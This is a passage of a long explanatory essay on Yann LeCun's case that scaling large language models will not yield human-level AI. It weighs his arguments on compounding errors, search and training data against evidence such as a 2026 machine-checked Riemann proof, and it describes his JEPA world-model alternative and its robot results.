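# Yann LeCun's case that large language models will not lead to human-level AI

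## What LeCun claims and what he means by human-level AI

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University and the executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up he co-founded after leaving Meta in late 2025. He is best known for convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small visual patterns all over an image. His system for reading handwritten digits went into bank machines in the mid-1990s and at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At Meta he was chief AI scientist. In June 2025, a few months before he left, the company brought in the 28-year-old Alexandr Wang to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the reorganisation changed whom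 LeCun reported to.

LeCun is also a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs), the technology most of the AI industry now builds on. He thinks LLMs are useful products, but he does not think making them bigger will produce a machine with the full abilities of a human.

### How an LLM works

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 30% and "sofa" 10%, and spread the rest over thousands of others. During training, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and keep adjusting its numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions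 t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t.

The network generates text by using its probabilities to pick a token, adding the token to the text and running again on the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation.

A second stage of training makes the raw predictor helpful. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* between LeCun and a Google research executive, describes the main methods. In one, experts write good answers for the network to imitate. In another, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the network's outputs, and the developer adjusts the network to make high-rated outputs more likely. When the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can run or check it, so nobody needs to rate it by hand.

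### Three claims that people run together

LeCun claims that nobody will reach human-level AI just by making text-trained LLMs bigger. "This is just not going to happen," he said in a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He had told the news agency AFP much the same that February, and Fortune (2025) reported in March that most academics in the field appeared to agree with him. That report may be out of date, since the field changes quickly.

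LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end is about where money and talent go. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he said an industry with hundreds of billions invested is counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He worries that this bet crowds out better ideas, and argued in a newspaper interview summarised by NYU (2026) that the industry's heavy emphasis on LLMs could stall the development of genuinely intelligent systems.

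LeCun also claims that human-level AI is not imminent. He called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Any one of these could be true without the others. Suppose the scaling claim is right and somebody finds the missing idea next spring: the timing claim would then be wrong. Or suppose scaling works but takes thirty years. The dead-end claim needs the most support, because even if LLMs alone will never be enough, they might still make up a large part of whatever is. LeCun half-allows this himself. He told the investor anneliesgamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language "will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". (The investor's firm has a stake in AMI Labs, so the interview is a friendly one.)

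In the same interview, LeCun acknowledges that LLMs are useful, that there is a market for them, and that they work especially well for coding and mathematics, where reasoning is more or less manipulating symbols. He says in *Daedalus* that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science, but he thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs have to come first.

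### What counts as an LLM

The scaling claim depends on what counts as an "LLM", and LeCun does not always use the term in the same way. In *Daedalus* he says that there is no search in a "pure LLM", which produces one token after another and never compares whole answers. In some other systems, the LLM writes many candidate answers and a separate network rates them to pick the best. LeCun describes these systems as "no longer pure LLMs". Later in the same conversation, though, he seems to count them as LLMs when he speaks of "LLMs that produce lots of token sequences" and rate them, which he says is a very primitive form of search.

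The definition of an LLM matters here because developers no longer sell pure LLMs. Current systems add reinforcement learning, tools, images and programs that check answers. If any such addition means a system is no longer an LLM, LeCun's claim that scaling LLMs won't produce human-level AI can never be proven wrong, because any system that succeeded wouldn't count as an LLM.

The programmer antirez accuses LLM sceptics of this move, though without naming LeCun. His example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose workings are public. Like other LLMs, R1 predicts the next token, and it contains no explicit symbolic reasoning. A sister model, R1 Zero, learned to reason at a similar level without worked examples from humans. Its developers had it generate chains of reasoning and rewarded the good ones. Another project, S1, needed only about 1,000 examples to get complex reasoning out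 of a model. To antirez, this suggests that "reasoning models are just LLMs" and that next-token training had already built most of what reasoning requires.

On R1 at least, antirez seems to be right, even by LeCun's own test. The reward acts during training, but when R1 answers a question it writes a single long chain of tokens, with no second network choosing between drafts. That makes it a pure LLM in the *Daedalus* sense, so its abilities are evidence about what LLMs can do. This reading fits LeCun's remark to anneliesgamble that writing out reasoning step by step is a very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive systems to approach real reasoning. He meant this as a complaint about LLMs, which would make no sense if these systems were something else.

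LeCun's criticism also applies to systems that add images. In *Daedalus* he criticises the attempt to "tokenize the world", meaning to cut video frames into small squares, treat the squares like words and have a giant model predict the next frames. It is less clear whether his criticism covers generate-and-select systems. LeCun holds that an intelligent machine needs one component to search for solutions and another to check them, so a developer who adds a checker to an LLM supplies something he said was missing. His remaining objection is that these systems search through strings of tokens rather than abstract representations, which keep the gist of a situation and drop the detail.

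Together, these remarks suggest a claim that evidence could refute. No system will reach human-level AI if its core is a network trained to predict tokens and it reasons by producing tokens, whatever rewards, tools, images or checkers its builders add. LeCun has not said exactly this, but his claim that LLMs are a dead end has to be about this strong, because the hundreds of billions are going into systems with all of those additions. If he means only that a text predictor without them won't become a human-level mind, he is very probably right, but that gives investors little reason to change course.

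### AMI, AGI and superintelligence

LeCun prefers to call the goal advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. In *Daedalus* he defines it as the kind of intelligence observed in animals and humans. It need not be at human level, since "even nonhuman animals are really smart". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed by Language Log, he said it involves mental models of how the world works, learned from the senses, along with consistent memory, planning, reasoning, and safety that comes from the design rather than from later fine-tuning.

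LeCun uses "human-level AI" to mean a system with all the capabilities of humans, perhaps performing better than them in some areas. He says this is what people really mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name he dislikes because it implies that human intelligence is general. He likes AMI partly because it avoids that implication and partly because his team pronounced it "ami", French for friend. He is also willing to call advanced intelligence artificial superintelligence (ASI), because that term assumes nothing about what human intelligence is like, but he sets no threshold for it.

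A cat has the kind of intelligence that AMI refers to. LeCun says current AI systems, including those that pass bar exams, don't come close to a cat, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning. An LLM can therefore beat most people at many tasks and still, on his definition, lack something that a cat has.

### The argument against "general"

LeCun makes his fullest case against calling human intelligence general in a February 2026 position paper with three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the premise that humans are specialists. Evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess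 player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since programmers can without much difficulty write software that beats him soundly. On this view, we think we are general because we can't see our own blind spots.

Their next premise, that no learner can be best at everything, rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if you average over every possible problem, all search algorithms perform equally well, so an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. The theorem is true, but nearly all of the problems in that average are patternless noise, which nobody needs to solve. The theorem still allows for a single learner that does well on every problem with the sort of structure our world has.

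The authors also make a more practical argument for specialisation. Energy and computing power are finite, tasks can compete for space inside one network, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because its makers designed it for that one job. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. One objection is that a single large model can already do law, code and chemistry. The authors respond that many such models route each query to a specialised part of the network, and so specialise internally. But if one network with specialised parts counts as specialisation, their argument is no longer a reason against building one system that does everything.

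The authors conclude from these premises that "general" is the wrong word for the goal. If AGI means the ability to do anything computable, finite resources rule it out. If it means doing what humans do, it isn't general, and it leaves out valuable things humans can't do. If it means outperforming humans at most paid work, testers would face an ever-growing list of tasks. The authors propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills.

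Speed of learning is sensible to measure, and arguably closer to what we mean by intelligence than a list of test scores. But a tester still has to choose which new skills to time, which brings back part of the problem with the list. The paper openly acknowledges that it does not define "useful". "Any task humans can do" is about as broad as anything AGI enthusiasts ask for, and SAI is a higher bar than human-level AI because it requires beating humans at all of those tasks.

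The dispute had become public before the paper appeared. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximate Turing machines, so their architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the Boeing 747.

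Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in all computable environments, nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which means being able to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they do not consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

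This is correct as a point about the space of all possible problems, but it doesn't really answer the remark about the 747. Nothing in our evolutionary past required jet engines, yet humans learned to build them, and a range that wide deserves a name. Both sides agree that humans are finite and remarkably adaptable, so much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call this. That disagreement also has little bearing on LLMs. LeCun himself treats human-level AI as a coherent goal that machines will reach, and the narrowness of human intelligence does not imply that a token predictor cannot match it.

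### A machine that proves theorems and cannot clear a table

The definition of human-level AI determines whether a system that is brilliant at mathematics but useless in a kitchen qualifies. LeCun has drawn this contrast for some time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* quotes him asking why we have systems that win mathematical Olympiads but no domestic robots, and no cars that teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old does.

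The contrast became much starker in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and two organisations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed it the next day. Wang, still running AI at Meta, saw the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*.

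The joke is fair by LeCun's definition of human-level AI. Humans can drive and clear tables, so a system that can't do these things lacks some human capabilities, however good it is at mathematics. It also falls short of AMI if it can't understand the physical world and plan in it. But Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any *cognitive* task that humans can do, a definition that a machine with no hands could meet. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that this definition seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. So when LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how near the goal is, they are partly talking about different goals.

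The Riemann system doesn't clearly qualify as human-level AI under the cognitive definition either. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the result does not mean AGI has arrived, because a gifted mathematician had to guide the work for months. His objection is about autonomy, so it would still hold if robots that can clear a table were common.

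SAI gives the oddest result. If specialisation is the right aim, a theorem prover doesn't fail because it can't clear a table, just as a protein-folding system doesn't fail because it can't do laundry. Yet LeCun treats the lack of capable robots as proof that AI is missing something big. These positions are consistent only if SAI is judged by how quickly a system can learn new skills, not by the skills it already has. The test for the Riemann system, or any successor, is then whether it could learn to clear a table if given a robot arm and the teenager's 20 hours of practice.

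## The arguments against language models, and how they have held up

LeCun has three main reasons for thinking that a token predictor will never reach human level: its errors accumulate, it doesn't search for answers, and text contains too little information about the world. He had made all three arguments by March 2024, when models were far weaker, so there is now considerable evidence on each.

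### Compounding errors

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department, put the argument in one formula. Suppose each token an LLM writes has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer, roughly a paragraph, has a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004%. A better model only delays this decline. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

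The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda lists them: e stays constant throughout the answer, errors occur independently, and the model never recovers from an error.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that every token is equally likely to be wrong. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine most words in a sentence. The paper collects studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, and suggests that the serious errors happen at these "key" tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, with a 1% error rate at those and almost none elsewhere, it will be correct 61% of the time. With a 1% error rate at every token, it would be correct only 0.004% of the time.

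If a fixed share of tokens are key, the decay is slower but still exponential. At 5%, a 10,000-token answer contains 500 key tokens, and the chance of success drops below 1% again. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the answer, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but have not measured. It's also not obvious that an error is fatal when it falls on a token that depends on distant context.

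Recovery makes a much bigger difference. Reasoning models often go back and correct a wrong step, and what usually matters is whether the final answer is right. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. Suppose the model goes off track with probability e at each token and, once off, gets back on with probability r. The chance that it is on track then levels off at r/(r + e), however long the answer gets. With e at 1% and r at 10%, it levels off at about 91%. These numbers are made up, and r for a real model could be much lower. Miranda proposes to test which curve fits better, using a model paired with a proof checker, but gives no results.

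LeCun could reply that a mistake the model later fixes never took it outside the set of correct answers. This answers the objection by counting only the mistakes an LLM never fixes as errors. But e is then the rate of those mistakes alone, which could be far lower than the rate of all mistakes, and LeCun gives no estimate of it in his slides.

Newer theoretical work supports LeCun's argument. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that the chance of an acceptable answer falls exponentially with length if every step carries some minimum risk of a serious error. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so it can't settle whether real models fail this way. The paper is more useful for understanding which tasks suffer most. In code, whether a line is right depends mainly on nearby lines, so a checker can catch a mistake soon after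 it happens. In a poem, one word can depend on every other word, including those not yet written, so checking the unfinished text can't show whether it is going well.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how accurate a checker must be when a model attempts a step, submits it to the checker and retries if it fails. In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and the model may try each step up to 12 times. If 0.02% of the steps that pass are wrong, the whole task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without retries, the chance of passing all 100 checks would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

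But retries don't fix wrong steps that pass the check. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and the model never repairs them, the chance of success is again at best 37%. It still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but with the checker's error rate in place of the model's.

Compounding errors are a reasonable concern for long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or undo, as when an agent has already sent the wrong payment, but they don't show that LLMs are "doomed". The same concern applies to LeCun's own proposed planner, which runs a world model repeatedly on its own predictions. Its errors would compound in the same way unless new observations corrected them.

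### Search and planning

LeCun's complaint about search starts with the amount of computation an LLM does for each token. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before picking a token, so a one-word answer to a hard question takes about as much computation as a one-word answer to an easy one. A person would think longer about the hard question, try a few approaches and drop those that fail. In the 2024 slides, LeCun wrote that LLMs "do not really reason" or plan, and he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things they are not good for.

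The fixed limit on computation applies to each token, not to the whole answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers runs the network 10,000 times, and each run can use what the earlier runs wrote. LeCun may be right that this is inefficient, but that doesn't show that the method stops working at some level of difficulty.

The evidence supports LeCun on the value of search. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment on a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% to 74% when researchers had it branch into several partial solutions and search among them. Liu and colleagues report that eight reasoning models, given two maths problems to solve in one answer, got both right 8.2% of the time on average. When the models had many tries, 128 for most of them, at least one try was fully right for 33.3% of the pairs, though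 matching that rate in practice would take a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. But the researchers in the puzzle experiment added search by running a procedure around an existing LLM, which hardly suggests that LLMs are a dead end.

Adam Brown, a physicist who works on Google's Gemini models, defended LLMs against LeCun in a debate in late 2025. When the moderator asked whether LLMs understand meaning, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*. Brown compared training to evolution, which produced brains by following the simple rule of leaving more offspring. Training follows a simple rule too, and at a large enough scale it might produce complicated abilities that nobody designed.

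The Decoder reports that Brown cited as evidence Olympiad problems that models had solved without seeing them in training, and research that found circuits inside the networks for doing mathematics that no one had programmed. Google's system did better than all but about a dozen people at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*. Brown saw no sign of progress levelling off, while LeCun thought it was saturating.

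### The Riemann proof

In mathematics, the following year's results supported Brown. De Toffoli and Duede list them in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released hundreds more solutions. Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

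The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes up to a given number can differ from its expected value. LeCun's 2024 slides demonstrate Meta's image generator with a prompt for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows.

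The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) checked it at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled, the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted it.

Now apply LeCun's formula. At one unrecoverable error per million lines, a rate any programmer would envy, the chance that all 17 million lines are right is about 4 in 100 million. Yet they are right. (The sum fits only the original version. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewrite of about 76,000 lines, which at the same error rate would have a 93% chance.)

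Claude didn't need an error rate below one per million lines to write the proof, because it could correct its mistakes along the way. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so Claude could try again after a mistake without losing the whole proof. This is much like the scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse, with a checker that is close to perfect. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that errors are unrecoverable, at least for an LLM working with a checker. It also means that mathematics no longer belongs on the 2024 list of weaknesses.

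It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's letter. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the full-scale version of that plan. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Their argument is based on one that Stepanov used to settle a related problem, but Stepanov's relied on multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that detail alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

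Marcus's objection that a human had to guide the work seems right for this theorem, but it doesn't hold for new mathematics in general. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give humans insight and these proofs don't. Mathematicians have good reason to care about that, but it has little bearing on whether the machine can reason.

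LeCun can still partly defend his position. Lean did the checking and Alpöge did much of the steering, and LeCun has long held that an intelligent system needs a part that checks solutions. But this defends only the narrow claim about pure LLMs. The industry is paying for LLMs with checkers attached, and in this case that combination solved the most famous open problem in mathematics.

LeCun had already softened his position before the proof appeared. In Seoul in October 2026, he noted that AI can prove theorems, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026). A Korean report of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), says he described current AI as only replaying knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Mathematics had thus gone from a listed weakness to one of two exceptions in about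 two and a half years. According to a Chinese account, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), he explained that next-token prediction does well at coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences.

Ease of checking seems a likelier explanation than predictability for language models' success in mathematics and code. In both fields a machine can tell, with little computation and almost no error, whether an attempt worked. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of attempts, and the model can keep retrying until one passes. It is hard to see how predictability could explain the success, because for 167 years nobody managed to predict the next line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

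The Riemann proof is only weak evidence about fields without a checker, because the calculation in Liu and colleagues depends so heavily on how rarely the checker accepts a wrong step. No program can quickly determine whether a business strategy is sound, and it may take years to find out from the market. Majumdar treats medical diagnosis as an intermediate case, because a right answer exists but establishing it may take tests that nobody has run. He thinks no amount of extra information would settle what the correct output is in creative writing, but this limit applies to every kind of model, so it gives no reason to prefer LeCun's designs.

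### Too little data in text

LeCun's remaining argument compares what an LLM reads with what a small child sees. The older version comes from the 2024 slides. He used the newer one in the debate with Brown and again in an interview that *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reported in November 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
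| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data through the eyes | 20 million bytes per second | 2 million bytes per second |
| Total visual data | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data compared with the LLM's | about 50 times as much | about the same |

(The Decoder's report of the debate gives the old rate of 20 million bytes per second, but only 2 million, the figure in TeamDay's summary, leads to 10¹⁴ bytes.)

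In 2024 LeCun assumed that a child receives visual data through 2 million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bytes per second each. He has since cut the total rate by a factor of ten, which changed his comparison more than the growth in LLM training text did. Under the old figures, a baby took in more data than an LLM after 300 waking hours, or about a month, whereas under the new ones a child needs four years to match it.

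LeCun still concludes that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI, even though the number he cited in support has changed fifty-fold, so his conclusion can't depend very heavily on that number. His remaining argument is about the kind of data. Text records a narrow and abstract slice of what people know, and it leaves out much of what a child learns by watching things fall.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much a source teaches, because visual data are so redundant. At 2 million bytes per second, an hour spent looking at a blank ceiling counts for as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, yet a child learns almost nothing from it. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment earlier, whereas people have already condensed what they write. That doesn't mean a child learns less from sight than a model learns from text, because a learner has to see something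 happen many times to find out that it always happens.

People blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun because they receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data in his calculation and still develop full human intelligence. They do handle objects, move around and hear the results of their actions, so a mind may still need some direct contact with the world. But that is a weaker claim, and his calculation doesn't support it.

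Brown replied in the debate that speed of learning is the wrong comparison. TeamDay reports him saying that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but that this doesn't make the cat smarter. The chess program AlphaZero needed far more games than any grandmaster and became better than all of them. On this view, needing so much text makes LLMs inefficient but doesn't rule out their reaching human-level AI, provided the text exists. But by LeCun's account, 20 to 30 trillion tokens is already nearly all the public text on the internet, so a method that needs ten times as much will have to find another source.

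Developers now train their leading models on images and video as well as text, and LeCun accepts, in Jo's report, that LLMs capture the knowledge in all three. A calculation about text therefore can't show that these models will fall short. LeCun has to argue instead that they learn the wrong things from video because they try to predict it in much the same way as they predict words.

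## The alternative: machines that learn a model of the world

LeCun's alternative starts from how quickly people and animals learn physical skills. Besides the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice, he mentions in his 2024 Harvard slides a 10-year-old who can clear the dinner table on the first try and a house cat that plans complicated movements without language. He thinks they can do this because they have a world model, which lets them predict what an action will do before they try it.

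Machines can now do some of this. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they needed millions of miles of driving data and years of engineering, so LeCun's point about the speed of learning still stands. Robots are further behind at clearing tables. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its robot controller π0.5 tidying kitchens in homes that were not in its training data, but such controllers are still unreliable. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports ten trials in which π0.5 picked up a banana about half the time.

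The driving comparison is a little unfair to machines, because a 17-year-old has spent nearly 100,000 waking hours in the world before the first lesson. LeCun plans to give machines a similar head start by having them watch a huge amount of video before practising only briefly.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun had been trying to train systems to predict video for at least ten years before LLMs took off. He hoped that such a system would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. In LeCun and Manyika, he says he was surprised when simple prediction worked so well for text instead.

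LeCun's explanation is that an LLM only has to assign probabilities to perhaps 100,000 tokens. There are about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all of them. Most of the details that distinguish one image from another are also unpredictable. The earlier frames of a video may show where a ball is heading, but not where every leaf on the tree behind it will be.

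The number of possible images doesn't settle the matter, though. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and LLMs handle this by predicting one token at a time. Tokenizing video allows the same approach. LeCun says this "doesn't work that well", but that is a claim about current results, which could change. Diffusion models, which he describes in the same conversation, avoid the problem differently. They start from noise and repeatedly adjust it to look more like real data, so they can produce a plausible frame without calculating its probability.

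The remaining argument is that a model that has to draw every leaf wastes much of its capacity and computing time on details that make no difference to what a robot should do next. This argument is easier to test, because researchers can compare how well the two kinds of model plan.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun set out his programme in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the future and leaves out the details. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule.

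A JEPA has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a representation, a list of numbers that works as a code for the image. The predictor takes the code for the present and an action, and predicts the code for the next moment. During training, the encoder also encodes the frame that actually came next, and the training procedure measures how far the prediction was from it:

error = ‖pred(enc(xₜ), aₜ) − enc(xₜ₊₁)‖²

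Here xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ is the action. Training adjusts both networks to shrink this error. The system does not have to redraw the frame, so the encoder can ignore details about the leaves and keep those about the ball.

But the encoder can also discard all the information in an image. If it gives every image the same code, the predictor can get zero error just by repeating that code. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs since 2022 has gone into preventing it.

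*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code by adding a second term to the training objective. This term projects a batch of codes onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from forming a bell curve. If every image has the same code, the values all land on one point and the penalty is large. To do well on both terms, the encoder must produce codes that differ between images but that the predictor can still predict. Earlier JEPAs relied on less transparent methods. One keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the target codes, which works in practice, though nobody fully understands why.

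### How it plans

To plan, the robot encodes what its camera sees now and a picture of the goal. A planning program then generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor predicts where each would lead, one step at a time. The program keeps the sequences whose last predicted code is closest to the goal's code, tries variations on them, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out the first action or first few, looks again and makes a new plan.

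LeCun wants to add safety terms to the cost function. A plan that gets the cup to the shelf by swinging the arm through a person would then score badly, and the robot would choose another. This is appealing because the limits apply whenever the robot plans and don't depend on what it learned from examples of good behaviour. But a safety term can only penalise what the model predicts, so it does nothing if the encoder has left the person out of its representation. The JEPA robot experiments of 2025 and the LeWorldModel tests scored plans only by distance to the goal, so they provide little evidence of how well safety terms would work.

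Planning step by step also fails for long tasks. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which nobody could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a flight. Getting to the airport becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and hail a taxi. Going down to the street becomes a goal for the next level, and so on down to the movements for standing up from a chair. Each higher level represents the world in less detail, which makes it possible to predict further ahead.

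LeCun admits to Manyika that deciding which level suits which problem is "a different story". LeWorldModel has only one level, and its developers list short planning horizons as a limitation and report that its errors compound over longer plans.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The best-known test of the approach on real robots came from LeCun's group at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The system learned by predicting the codes of hidden parts of each clip. To build V-JEPA 2-AC, they then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with a record of the arm's movements.

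They ran it on arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with objects it hadn't seen and no further training. For comparison they used Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to plan in much the same way as their own model. These are the success rates in the second lab, the only one with results for all three, over ten trials per task:

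| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. This is decent evidence for LeCun's argument about waste, but it isn't conclusive. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to try controlling a robot with Cosmos, and a team that specialised in video generators might have got better results from it. Both models predict in a compressed code, but Cosmos's code has to keep enough detail to redraw the picture.

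For the tasks that involved placing an object, the researchers gave the robot a picture of the finished job and two pictures of intermediate stages, so humans did the higher-level planning that LeCun wants machines to do. The researchers also helped by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked.

It is striking how far this is from the teenager. V-JEPA 2 watched more than ten times as much video as a 17-year-old has had waking hours, and its robot data came to about three times the length of a course of driving lessons. After all that, it grasped a cup 65% of the time across the two labs. (An update in March 2026 raised success at grasping by 20 percentage points.)

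### The results of 2026

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a related model that uses a large pretrained image encoder. To test whether it had learned any physics, its developers showed it clips in which an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to another place. Its prediction error rose sharply in all three simulated environments when objects jumped, but did not rise significantly when they changed colour. This is roughly the behaviour you'd want from a system that tracks where objects are and ignores how they look.

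Two preprints followed in late May, both with LeCun among the authors. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when a JEPA's code matches the real quantities behind what it sees, such as position and speed. They studied LeJEPA, the training method from which LeWorldModel takes its bell-curve penalty. In their simplest world, each hidden quantity z follows a bell curve and changes a little at every step:

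z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

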